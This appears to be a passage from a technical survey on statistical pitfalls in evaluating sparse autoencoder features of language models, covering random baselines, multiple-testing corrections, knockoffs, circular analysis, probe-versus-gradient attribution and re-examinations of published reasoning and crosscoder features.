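Taking the best restricted version for each score is a fair way to argue that no single score can certify an SAE, but not that a random SAE is as good as a trained one, because no restricted version matches the ordinary SAE on every score. Across both models and two types of SAE, the ordinary version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for predicting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing. In editing, it significantly beat the fully frozen versions in most comparisons (20 of 24) but never the soft-frozen version (0 of 6). With only three training runs each, the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence of equality.

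Training can also substantially change the random directions in the soft-frozen version. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has turned by 37 degrees, and the part that training can choose has a length of 0.6. Such a latent can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction that was at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen latent lining up with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but this covers only exact matches. Partial matches may be enough to edit a fact when the method can combine many latents.

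Their results fit this explanation. When they tightened the limit on similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.68. The score was 0.56 when the directions were drawn in the same way but completely fixed. They describe the scores as largely stable, which is reasonable for the first three, given the variation between runs. The drop to 0.56 suggests that even a little freedom to learn makes a large difference.

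The interpretability score depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder is still trained under both decoder restrictions. Freezing the encoder is therefore the more relevant control for this score, and it did considerably worse, with only about 30 percent of latents scoring above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. That is still a notable share of latents with usable descriptions, given that their activation patterns are random.

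### What a tie with a random baseline means

A similar argument took place earlier over saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that supposedly determine an image classifier's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) randomised a trained classifier's weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the maps. Some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, produced nearly the same map. The paper concluded that a map that hardly depends on the weights cannot explain what the model has learned.

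Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of task confounds this comparison between trained and random networks. If every image shows one object on a plain background, a map may highlight the object for both networks because nothing else in the image could matter. They designed simple tasks without this problem and found that some of the original conclusions may have been due to the original tasks rather than the saliency methods.

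Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower layers intact, and channels with large activations in those lower layers tend to keep a large influence on the output, so a correct map should stay partly the same. They also showed that a map of random noise passes the check easily, because it changes completely each time it is recomputed. Passing the check therefore does not prove that a method works, and the degree of change is a poor way to rank methods.

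Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies to language models because the trained and random networks process the same texts. A random transformer's activations still distinguish words, so an SAE can correctly find single-word latents in both networks. If the networks tie on the interpretability score, a high score does not prove learning, but the trained model's latents are not necessarily artefacts. Testing whether they are requires a measure on which learned structure should differ from structure inherited from the text, such as the spread over tokens that Heap and colleagues used, or a task whose answer cannot be read from the individual words.

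A trained and a random SAE can also tie because the score hardly responds to SAE quality. The editing test copies latent values from one city to another, such as from Tokyo to Paris, and checks whether the country changes while other facts, such as the language, stay the same. The score averages these two parts, so an edit that does nothing should fail the first, pass the second and score about 0.5. One of Korznikov and colleagues' restricted SAEs for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and predicted concepts exactly at chance, yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the ordinary SAE. At that layer, a trained SAE could therefore score only slightly higher than a random one even if the random one were useless.

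Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising current evaluation methods, not SAEs as such. They also consider the defence that latents might be meaningful in groups even if single latents are not. When they predicted concepts from five latents instead of one, the ordinary SAEs outperformed the best restricted version by 3.0 to 7.9 percent, which they regard as too little to support the defence. But a lead of this size is hard to interpret without knowing how large a perfect dictionary's lead would be. Synthetic data with planted features can supply that comparison, because a researcher can compute the same score for an SAE that has recovered the features, one that has not, and a random one. If the score does not separate the first two, we cannot conclude anything about a trained SAE from the score's failure to separate it from a random one on real activations.

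## Screening many features and false discoveries

Matched controls help a researcher judge one feature at a time. But SAE dictionaries contain thousands of latents, so searching a whole dictionary will turn up many that pass a test by chance.

Suppose 100 of an SAE's 16,000 latents are related to sentiment, and a researcher tests every latent and reports each one with a p-value below 0.05. If the tests have 80 percent power, meaning that each has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true relationship, they find 80 of the 100. They also flag 795 of the 15,900 unrelated latents, or 5 percent. So 795 of the 875 reported latents, or 91 percent, are false findings, even though each unrelated latent had only a 5 percent chance of passing. This share depends on how rare the true relationships are. If 4,000 latents were related to sentiment, the same tests would find 3,200 of them and flag 600 unrelated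 ones, so 16 percent of the findings would be false.

### Family-wise error and the false discovery rate

The family-wise error rate is the chance of reporting at least one false finding. For ten independent tests of unrelated latents at the 0.05 level, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. For 16,000 tests it is practically 100 percent. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5 percent by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so a latent needs p ≤ 0.05/16,000, or about 0.000003.

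The false discovery rate (FDR) is more lenient. It allows some false findings as long as they make up a small share of the list on average:

$$\mathrm{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{number of false findings}}{\text{number of findings}}\right],$$

where the fraction counts as 0 if the researcher reports nothing. The usual way to control it is a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. To keep the FDR at or below a level q across m tests, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with iq/m. The researcher then finds the largest i whose p-value is within its limit, and reports that latent and every latent with a smaller p-value.

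Here is the procedure for ten latents with q = 0.05. The Bonferroni limit is 0.005 for all of them.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Reported by Benjamini–Hochberg | Reported by Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes | no |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | yes | no |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no | no |
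| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.040 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.045 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.050 | no | no |

The researcher reports the latent at rank 3, although it exceeds its limit, because the latent at rank 5 is within its own limit. Without correction, the researcher would have reported six latents.

Both corrections miss many true relationships. We can estimate how many they miss in the example with 16,000 latents if we assume that the measurements are normally distributed and that all 100 related latents have the same true effect.

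| Rule | True findings | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 | 80 | 795 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 0.05 | about 8 | about 0.4 |
| Bonferroni | about 3 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, four times as many prompts | about 98 | about 5 |
| Bonferroni, four times as many prompts | about 83 | 0.05 |

A sample size that is adequate for one test is far too small for a screen of many features. Running four times as many prompts through a language model is usually easy, unlike in a medical study, where recruiting four times as many patients may be impossible.

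### Correlated latents

SAE latents are often correlated, because dictionaries can contain near-duplicates or split one concept among several latents. The Bonferroni correction still controls the family-wise error rate in this case, but it is stricter than necessary. For example, testing 1,000 latents that always have the same value amounts to a single test, but the correction still divides the significance threshold by 1,000.

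The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the FDR if the tests are independent or positively dependent, which roughly means that a high value of one test statistic makes high values of the others more likely. SAE latents may not meet this condition. In a top-k SAE, for example, only k latents can be active at once, so some of them will be negatively correlated.

Benjamini and Yekutieli's 2001 version works under any kind of dependence between the tests. It divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 10.3 for 16,000 tests. For the ten tests in the table, the divisor is 2.9 and the limits shrink to 0.0017, 0.0034, 0.0051 and so on. Only the first latent would then pass, fewer than with Bonferroni. With 16,000 tests, the 2001 version's limits are more lenient than Bonferroni's only from the eleventh latent on.

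Correlation also makes individual lists less reliable. The FDR is an average over hypothetical repetitions of the whole study. If 500 irrelevant latents are near-copies of one another, they will usually all fail the test, but occasionally they will all pass. The FDR can therefore be 5 percent even when one study's list consists mostly of false discoveries.

Repeating the whole search with shuffled labels, as in the previous section, accounts for correlations between latents because shuffling leaves the activations unchanged. After 1,000 shuffles, the researcher reports only latents whose real statistic is larger than about 95 percent of the recorded maxima. This threshold controls the family-wise error rate and falls automatically if many latents are near-duplicates. The statistics have to be on a common scale, or the latents with the noisiest measurements will supply most of the maxima.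 If several prompts come from the same template, the researcher should shuffle in a way that takes these groups into account.

### Why Bonferroni needs 320,000 control draws

Using the maximum also reduces the number of control draws needed. With B draws, the Monte Carlo p-value cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), so reaching the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/16,000 takes at least 319,999 draws. If every latent needed its own set of controls, the screen would take about 5 billion control ablations.

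A researcher who draws single control latents from the same dictionary will run out long before that. Only 15,999 other latents exist, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/16,000. That is 20 times the Bonferroni threshold, so even the most damaging latent in the dictionary would fail the test.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs fewer draws if many latents pass together. If 100 pass, the p-value limit is 100 × 0.05/16,000, which requires at least 3,199 draws per latent. Fitting a normal curve to a few dozen controls would also give very small p-values, but these depend on the curve's far tail, and so few draws reveal almost nothing about it. Using the maximum over shuffled labels avoids the problem because it turns the whole screen into one test, for which 1,000 shuffles are plenty.

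### Hidden multiplicity

All of these corrections depend on the number of tests, and researchers often run more tests than they count. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a model has a sentiment direction that changes its verdicts, and tries 3 layers, 2 SAEs, 2 sets of prompts and 4 steering strengths, for 48 versions of the experiment in all. If no such direction exists and the versions are independent, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 91 percent. The real chance is lower, because neighbouring steering strengths give similar results, but it is still far above 5 percent. If the paper describes only the version that worked, readers can't correct its p-value because they don't know how many versions the researcher tried.

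*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that when several explanations fit the data equally well, searching a larger and more complex set of candidates is more likely to return a spurious one. Correcting the p-values does not remove this risk.

Uncounted tests are a problem in brain research too. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* uses the term "vibration of the effect" for how much a result changes with arbitrary choices in the analysis. It describes how researchers can alternate for months between preliminary plots and tests until they no longer know which came first, which leaves them unable to say how many tests they ran.

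The best remedy is to fix the analysis in advance and label any analyses added later. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Yifeng Guo, Yanran Li and Xiang Chen list which analyses they specified before computing the outcome and which they added after seeing the aggregate results. They also report that a planned criterion held in only one of their four models, when it had to hold in at least three.

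### Inflated effects

Correcting for the number of tests does not correct the estimated effect sizes. Ren, Wei and Candès (2020) illustrate this in *Derandomizing Knockoffs* with many quantities whose true values are all below 0.8. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.1, a few will probably come out above 1, and anyone who looks only at the largest measurements will overestimate the true values.

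Suppose that ablating each of the 100 related latents truly lowers the logit difference by 0.28, again with a standard error of 0.1. These numbers give the 80 percent power assumed above. To pass the ordinary 0.05 threshold, a latent needs a measured effect of about 0.2. The related latents that pass have an average measured effect of 0.315, which is 12 percent above the true effect. The Bonferroni threshold requires a measured effect of 0.47, and the few related latents that pass it average about 0.5, or 1.8 times their true effect. The stricter threshold therefore removes nearly all the false findings but exaggerates the effects of the true ones much more.

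If none of the 16,000 latents had any effect, the largest measured effect would still be around 0.4.

### Double dipping

The same bias can also create significant results when a researcher selects and tests features on the same data. Neuroscientists call this double dipping or circular analysis.

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues demonstrated this problem with brain scans of people who judged pictures of objects. They used all the scanning runs to select the voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that responded differently to any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even runs, which they had already used to select the voxels. The classifier identified both the type of object and the person's task with more than 90 percent accuracy. It did just as well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

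The split came too late because the selection had already used the even runs, so it favoured voxels whose noise happened to look alike in both halves. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected the voxels on independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75 percent and remained significant. An interpretability researcher makes the same mistake by choosing the latents that correlate best with sentiment over all the prompts and then cross-validating a probe on them.

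Correcting for multiple testing at the selection stage does not prevent this. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues placed a region in an artificial brain that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with the family-wise error rate held at 5 percent, and then tested whether it responded more to A than to B. The true difference was zero, but the test was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations. The region was real, but its edges included voxels that were selected because noise had raised their response to A.

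Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined all 134 functional brain imaging studies that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them. They do not think the main claims of all 57 were wrong, because the distortion may have been small or affected only a minor result.

Double dipping can be harder to spot when the researcher only sorts the data. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which a group of neurons shows no overall response to a treatment, so the researchers split the neurons by their activity beforehand. The neurons that started low now seem to become more active in response to the treatment. But some of them started low only by chance, and would have returned to their usual level without any treatment. The same would happen if a researcher divided latents into "weak" and "strong" before fine-tuning a model.

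Selection is harmless if it is independent of the result under the null hypothesis. For example, keeping only latents that are active on at least 1 percent of tokens does not use the sentiment labels, so it can't favour latents that match them by chance.

### Confirmation on new prompts

Researchers can correct both the inflated effects and the double dipping by fixing the list of selected latents and the test, then measuring those latents once on held-out prompts. This second measurement gives an unbiased estimate of the effect. In the earlier example, the latents that passed Bonferroni at 0.5 would average 0.28 on the new prompts.

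Splitting the data also allows a lenient first stage. Suppose the researcher takes all 875 latents with p < 0.05, tests them on a second set of prompts of the same size, and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the 875 new p-values. Under the same assumptions as before, this yields about 30 true findings and one or two false ones. Applying the procedure once to all the prompts would yield about 59 true findings and 3 false ones. Splitting the data reduces power but gives effect sizes that the researcher can trust.

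The second set has to be independent of both the first set and the selection process. If both sets come from the same five sentence templates, a latent that responds to one template's wording will pass on both. If the researcher looks at the held-out results, adjusts the selection and looks again, the held-out set is being used for selection too. Confirmation also doesn't detect errors that both sets share. For example, a latent for exclamation marks will predict positive reviews in every new sample if enthusiastic reviewers keep using them.

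### How knockoffs work

In *Panning for Gold*, Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016) developed a method that controls the FDR without p-values when searching for the variables that matter to an outcome, such as the genetic variants that influence a disease. They gave each variable a synthetic counterpart, called a knockoff, to serve as its control.

Their null hypothesis, unlike that of an ordinary correlation test, is that a variable gives no further information about the outcome once all the other variables are known. A latent that correlates with sentiment only because it tends to occur with a real sentiment latent is therefore null. If two latents always have the same value, each is also null given the other, even if sentiment can be read perfectly from either one.

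In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied the method to an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The procedure had five steps.

1. **Reduce the dictionary.** Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, because estimating the correlations between latents takes more sentences than latents.
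2. **Build the knockoffs.** Each of the 512 latents gets a synthetic double. Swapping any latents with their doubles must leave the joint distribution of all 1,024 columns unchanged, and the construction must not use the sentiment labels.
3. **Let them compete.** A logistic regression predicts sentiment from all 1,024 columns at once, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
4. **Compare each latent with its double.** The statistic is W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|, the size of the latent's weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
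5. **Set the threshold.** The threshold τ is the smallest t for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge t\}}\le q.$$

The last step works because a null latent is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of strongly negative statistics therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. With q = 0.1, a list of 20 latents is acceptable if at most one latent has an equally large negative statistic. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the procedure reports either at least ten latents at this level or none.

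Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a statistic of −0.158 or below. If the knockoffs are valid, a ratio of 129 to 11 is good evidence that many of the selected latents carry information about sentiment.

### What the knockoff result supports

Whether the knockoffs are valid is doubtful. The guarantee requires the distribution of the latents to be known, and Enkhbayar approximated it with a normal distribution. For a single latent x that has been centred on zero and scaled to a variance of 1, the construction is

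$$\tilde x=(1-s)\,x+\sqrt{2s-s^2}\;u,$$

where u is random normal noise and s, at most 0.95 in this study, sets how different the double is. The result has the right mean and variance but the wrong shape. The latent with the third-highest statistic was active on only 5 percent of the inputs, so it has the same value, zero, on the other 95 percent. Its knockoff has a different value on every input. Anyone could tell the two columns apart without seeing a single label, and the swapping condition rules that out.

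Candès and colleagues found preliminary evidence that the method tolerates some error in the distribution, so the result may still hold. A researcher could settle the question with a simulation, by generating artificial labels from, say, 50 of the real latents, running the whole procedure and counting how many of the selected latents are not among the 50. Enkhbayar reports no such check, and says in one place that the guarantee depends on the normal approximation and in another that it needs no assumption of normality.

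The result also comes from one random seed. Knockoffs are generated randomly, so a second run on the same data produces different knockoffs and can select different latents. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) warns that two runs "may result in wildly different rejection sets". Ren and colleagues recommend running the procedure many times and keeping the variables it selects in at least half of the runs, which they prove limits the expected number of false findings. Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, limit the FDR by converting each run into e-values, a measure of evidence that can be averaged across runs without losing the guarantee. Either remedy would take little computation for 512 latents and a logistic regression.

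Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) limits the average share of false discoveries over repetitions of the study, and the share in any one list can be higher. More than 10 percent of the 129 discoveries may therefore be false, although Enkhbayar suggests that a researcher can now report that at most 10 percent are.

There was no held-out test either, so the logistic classifier's 77.4 percent accuracy was measured on the sentences used to fit it. Enkhbayar also reports that the selected latents' average statistic is 5.40 times the average size of the others', and calls anything above 2 to 3 meaningful. This comparison is circular, because the same statistics decided which latents were selected. If all 512 statistics had come from one normal distribution centred on zero, the top quarter would still average about twice the size of the rest. The reported ratio is higher, but it's hard to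 say how impressive it is without a baseline for this method.

The weakest claim is that the 75 percent of latents that the procedure did not select "represent noise or spurious correlations". Failing to reject a null hypothesis does not show that it is true. In the earlier example, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure missed 92 of 100 related latents. Knockoffs can miss latents for further reasons:

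- Latents that share information with others can be null by definition, and the penalty in the regression tends to keep one member of a correlated group and drop the rest.
- If some latents nearly duplicate one another, this construction makes every knockoff very similar to its original, so even a strongly related latent has trouble beating its own double.
- A latent for grammar or film titles may be irrelevant to sentiment and still be a real feature of the model.

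Some of the rejected latents may be related to sentiment, judging from the published figures. If all 383 were null, their statistics should average zero or slightly less, because selection removed only large positive values. They average 0.011, about 2.4 standard errors above zero if we treat the latents as independent.

Enkhbayar also interprets the latents with the most negative statistics as misleading features that the method correctly exposed. Under the procedure, half of the null latents should have negative statistics, so a few strongly negative ones need no special explanation. The study supports the narrower claim that some of the 512 most active latents carry information about the sentiment labels and that the 129 selected are good candidates. It did not test the other 32,256 latents.

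### A real association without the claimed effect

Even a perfect version of this study would not show whether Pythia uses the 129 latents, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. A reported latent can be a false discovery in two ways. It may be unrelated to the behaviour, an error that Bonferroni, Benjamini–Hochberg and knockoffs control. Or it may be related to the behaviour but lack the causal effect the researcher claims. Correcting for multiple tests does not reduce the second error, and a larger sample only makes the association more certain.

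Guo and colleagues examine the causal error mathematically. Let H be a model's activations on a prompt and F(H) its output, in their case the log-probability of the correct answer. An intervention adds an edit Δ(H). The gradient ∇F(H) lists how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. Multiplying the edit by these sensitivities and averaging over prompts gives what they call the intervention's attribution,

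$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big],$$

which approximates the effect of the edit as long as the edit is small.

They first show that activations and outputs on ordinary prompts generally do not determine this quantity. Suppose an activation has two entries, and two prompts give the activations (1, 0) and (3, 0) with outputs 1 and 3. Because the second entry is zero on both prompts, the output could be the first entry alone, the first entry plus 100 times the second, or the first entry minus 100 times the second. Steering along the second entry would then have no effect, a large positive effect or a large negative effect, respectively. The data are the same in all three cases, so every correlation, rank test and probe gives the same result.

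The problem arises whenever the average edit points outside the directions in which the observed activations differ. Guo and colleagues checked how often this happens in their own data, after grouping prompts with the same task, answer and length. Typically, more than 99.9 percent of a steering edit's length lay outside those directions. The figure is this high partly because the groups were small. None had more than 11 prompts, so the differences between their activations could span at most ten dimensions in a space of thousands. With more prompts per group, more of the edit might lie within the observed directions.

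A researcher who has the model's weights can still find the effect by computing the gradient or carrying out the intervention. The result means that no statistic based only on ordinary activations and outputs can replace those steps without further assumptions about the model.

### Why a probe predicts the wrong effect

A linear probe does make a prediction about interventions. If the output rises by 2 for each unit of a latent's activation across prompts, the probe implies that adding one unit will raise the output by 2. Guo and colleagues write ρ(Δ) for this implied change and prove that its gap from the attribution always has three parts:

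$$\rho(\Delta)-\alpha(\Delta)=s+c(\Delta)-e(\Delta).$$

- **Curvature, s.** They call this part the Stein residual. The probe fits one slope across prompts, but the intervention depends on the local slope at each prompt. If the output is the cube of the activation and two prompts have activations 0 and 2, the outputs are 0 and 8, and the probe's slope is 4. The local slopes are 0 and 12, which average 6.
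- **Omitted variables, c.** The latent may vary together with something else that the model actually uses. If two entries always have the same value and the output depends only on the second, a probe on the first has a slope of 1, but steering the first has no effect.
- **Edits that vary with sensitivity, e.** This part arises in ablation, where the size of the edit depends on how active the latent is. Suppose the latent has a value of 2 on a prompt where the output is insensitive to it, and 0 on a prompt where the sensitivity is 1. Deleting it changes nothing on either prompt. Multiplying the average edit (−1) by the average sensitivity (0.5) wrongly predicts a change of −0.5.

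The omitted-variable problem is familiar from ordinary statistics. It also arises when an intervention edits a latent at every token but the probe reads only the last token.

### Gradients and probes tested against real ablations

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model and eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts with a feature-importance method that accounts for correlations between latents, and corrected for multiple tests within each task using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 0.05. They made their comparisons on 1,755 other prompts.

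For the selected latents, the attribution of a small steering edit was typically 3 to 5 percent of the probe's slope. Another test set single latents to zero and compared the actual change in the output with two predictions, one from the gradient on that prompt and one from the probe. The prediction errors are in standard deviations of the log-probability within a task.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
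|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The scoring explains much of why the probe's sign accuracy, 17 to 35 percent, is worse than guessing. The probe uses only the last token, so it predicts exactly zero whenever the latent is inactive there, and a prediction of zero was counted as the wrong sign. Average errors are a fairer comparison, and the gradient's are still much lower.

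Guo and colleagues also tried probes that average over all the tokens. Averaging nearly eliminated the cases in which the probe did not respond to the edit. But the probes still overestimated the effects, and they disagreed with the attribution on sign for 16 to 54 percent of latents, depending on the model and the kind of average. Some of these disagreements are noise. Among the 141 selected cases in which both the last-token probe's slope and the steering attribution were clearly different from zero, 27 had opposite signs. Sign reversals are therefore less common than the headline figures suggest, but large errors in size are common.

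One example shows how the gap affects the choice of a latent. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Deleting the top-ranked latent for this task raised the probability to 0.353, while deleting the latent ranked 23rd out of 39 raised it to 0.403 with an edit only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this illustration after the main analysis, under a rule that required a difference in favour of their method, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

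Their comparison of whole sets of latents on held-out prompts is a better guide. Sets chosen by attribution had larger ablation effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by the feature-importance method in 23 of the 28, but the confidence interval for the average advantage included zero. So a good observational screen may find latents that are nearly as effective as those chosen by attribution, even though its scores don't predict how large the effects will be.

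When Guo and colleagues steered the selected latents by five times their maximum activation, the gradient attribution was off by more than half its size in most cases. If a researcher computes attributions for 16,000 latents and reports the largest, selection will inflate these too, which is why the comparison of sets needed held-out prompts. And as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, accurately predicting an ablation's effect does not show that the latent is necessary or sufficient for the behaviour in general.

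### Screening as a source of hypotheses

Researchers who screen latents often reply that they are only generating hypotheses. This justifies lenient thresholds at the first stage if a later experiment will reject the false candidates, because true candidates removed by a strict correction never reach that experiment. In the opening example, the strict corrections kept 3 to 8 of the 100 related latents. Geneticists also work this way, and Ren and colleagues describe a design in which one study produces a list of candidate genetic variants and a second study tests them. Guo and colleagues likewise consider observational scores useful for finding candidates, but want claims about an intervention to rest on evidence from that intervention.

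The defence holds if the later experiment takes place, uses new prompts and tests the causal claim. The paper should also give the number of latents it screened and call the results candidates. A list that is 91 percent false is then acceptable, because a computer can ablate 875 latents on new prompts in a reasonable time.

It's less convincing if a person then has to read the texts on which each latent is most active. At ten minutes per latent, reading for 875 latents would take about 146 hours and wouldn't remove most of the false ones. A latent unrelated to sentiment can still respond consistently to something else, such as past-tense verbs, and a reader who expects sentiment may find a way to connect the two.

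Calling a study exploratory is no defence when the paper treats the screen's output as its result. This happens when the abstract says that the latents "encode" or "drive" a behaviour, when the reported effect sizes come from the prompts used for selection, or when an engineer builds a monitor from the list without further tests. Some latents that researchers had selected as reasoning features later failed such tests. The exploratory label does not help readers identify which 80 of the 875 latents are the true ones.

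## Re-examinations of published findings

Researchers have re-examined several published features and circuits using tests that were not in the original papers. Most of the findings held only in a narrower form, but few failed entirely.

### Reasoning features

Text in which a model works through a problem contains recurring phrases, such as "wait" and "let's break this down". Several research groups looked for latents involved in reasoning by comparing activations on such text with activations on ordinary text. They called the latents with the largest differences "reasoning features". Steering with these latents made models reason at greater length and with more confidence.

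The differences could come from the phrases alone. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They ran the same kind of search in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and kept the top 100 latents from each. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activate each latent into ordinary web text and measured how much the latent's peak activation rose. They expressed the rise as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation.

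Their headline result is that between 45 and 90 percent of the latents responded, depending on the combination and counting small effects. The table combines the 1,400 candidates from the 14 combinations in their main results.

| Rise in activation | Cohen's d | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

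Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classified each latent by the strongest effect, which places some latents higher in the table than a single method would. The shares would also be easier to interpret alongside those for randomly drawn latents, because many latents of any kind should respond when the tokens that most activate them are inserted.

They tested 248 of the remaining latents more stringently. A language model guessed what each latent detects, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and paraphrased reasoning text so that it should no longer do so. Text without reasoning counted against the latent if it produced more than half of the latent's peak activation, and a paraphrase did if it produced less than 5 percent. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. These counterexamples refute the claim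 that a latent tracks reasoning and nothing else, but they don't show how often it errs on ordinary text. A latent that was right 99 times in 100 could still fail if the search found the exceptions. Running the procedure on a latent constructed to track reasoning would show whether any latent can pass.

Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might favour phrases. They describe a reasoning activation as a fixed cue plus a part that varies with the problem and spreads evenly over many directions. Suppose the SAE's dictionary contains all these directions at right angles to one another, and training charges a penalty of λ for each unit of latent activation (an L1 penalty). If the activation has the value x along some direction, the best latent value is

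$$z=\operatorname{sign}(x)\,\max(|x|-\lambda/2,\;0).$$

Suppose the cue and the varying part each have a length of about 1, the varying part is spread over 100 directions, and λ = 0.4. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64 percent of its squared length. The varying part typically has a value of only 0.1 in each direction, so most of its values fall below the cut-off of 0.2, and it keeps about 1 percent of its squared length. A search for latents that separate reasoning from other text will then find the cue. Ma and colleagues offer this as motivation for their tests, not as a full account of SAE training. The effect would be weaker if real reasoning varied along only a few directions.

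The steering results add little. The paper describes the changes in accuracy as minimal, but steering with one latent lowered Gemma-3-12B's score on a set of difficult science questions from 37.9 to 13.6 percent. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so steering probably disrupted the model's answers in general.

These latents still distinguish reasoning-style text from other text, and Ma and colleagues accept that they can be useful for control. Ma and colleagues searched for their own candidates, so their re-test applies more to the selection method than to individual published features. Some of the earlier work is also easier to defend because the researchers chose latents for being active on a list of reasoning words. Such latents should respond to those words, though this does not justify calling them "reasoning features". Ma and colleagues leave open whether reasoning is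 spread over many latents, or whether some latents respond to both the phrases and the reasoning.

### Latents that seemed unique to a chat model

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, such as a base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it. Each latent has a single activation value but a separate decoder direction for each model. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, found latents whose decoder direction for the base model had almost zero length. A natural reading is that chat training created the concepts these latents represent.

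Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced many such latents to the training penalty. For a latent with activation f, the penalty is proportional to

$$f\,\big(\lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big),$$

the activation times the sum of the two lengths. This can make a concept look new in two ways.

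- **Complete shrinkage.** Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, the latent's activation is 1, and the penalty is 0.6 per unit of length. As in the formula above, training shortens each direction by 0.3. The lengths become 0.7 and 0, so the concept seems absent from the base model.
- **Latent decoupling.** Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 costs exactly as much as a chat-only latent and a base-only latent with one direction each. Training therefore has no reason to prefer the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with a cosine similarity of 1.

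To detect both problems, they calculated the multiple of each chat-only latent's contribution to the chat model that best fits the base model's activations, then divided it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 that both models contain it equally. They calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs, where decoupled concepts should appear, and for the reconstruction error, where shrunken ones should. In Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, the crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only latents, and most failed at least one of the two checks.

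Minder and colleagues then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active latents and does not penalise length. One shared latent now counts less toward this limit than two separate ones, and training no longer pushes weak directions to zero. Most of the crosscoder's chat-only latents passed both checks.

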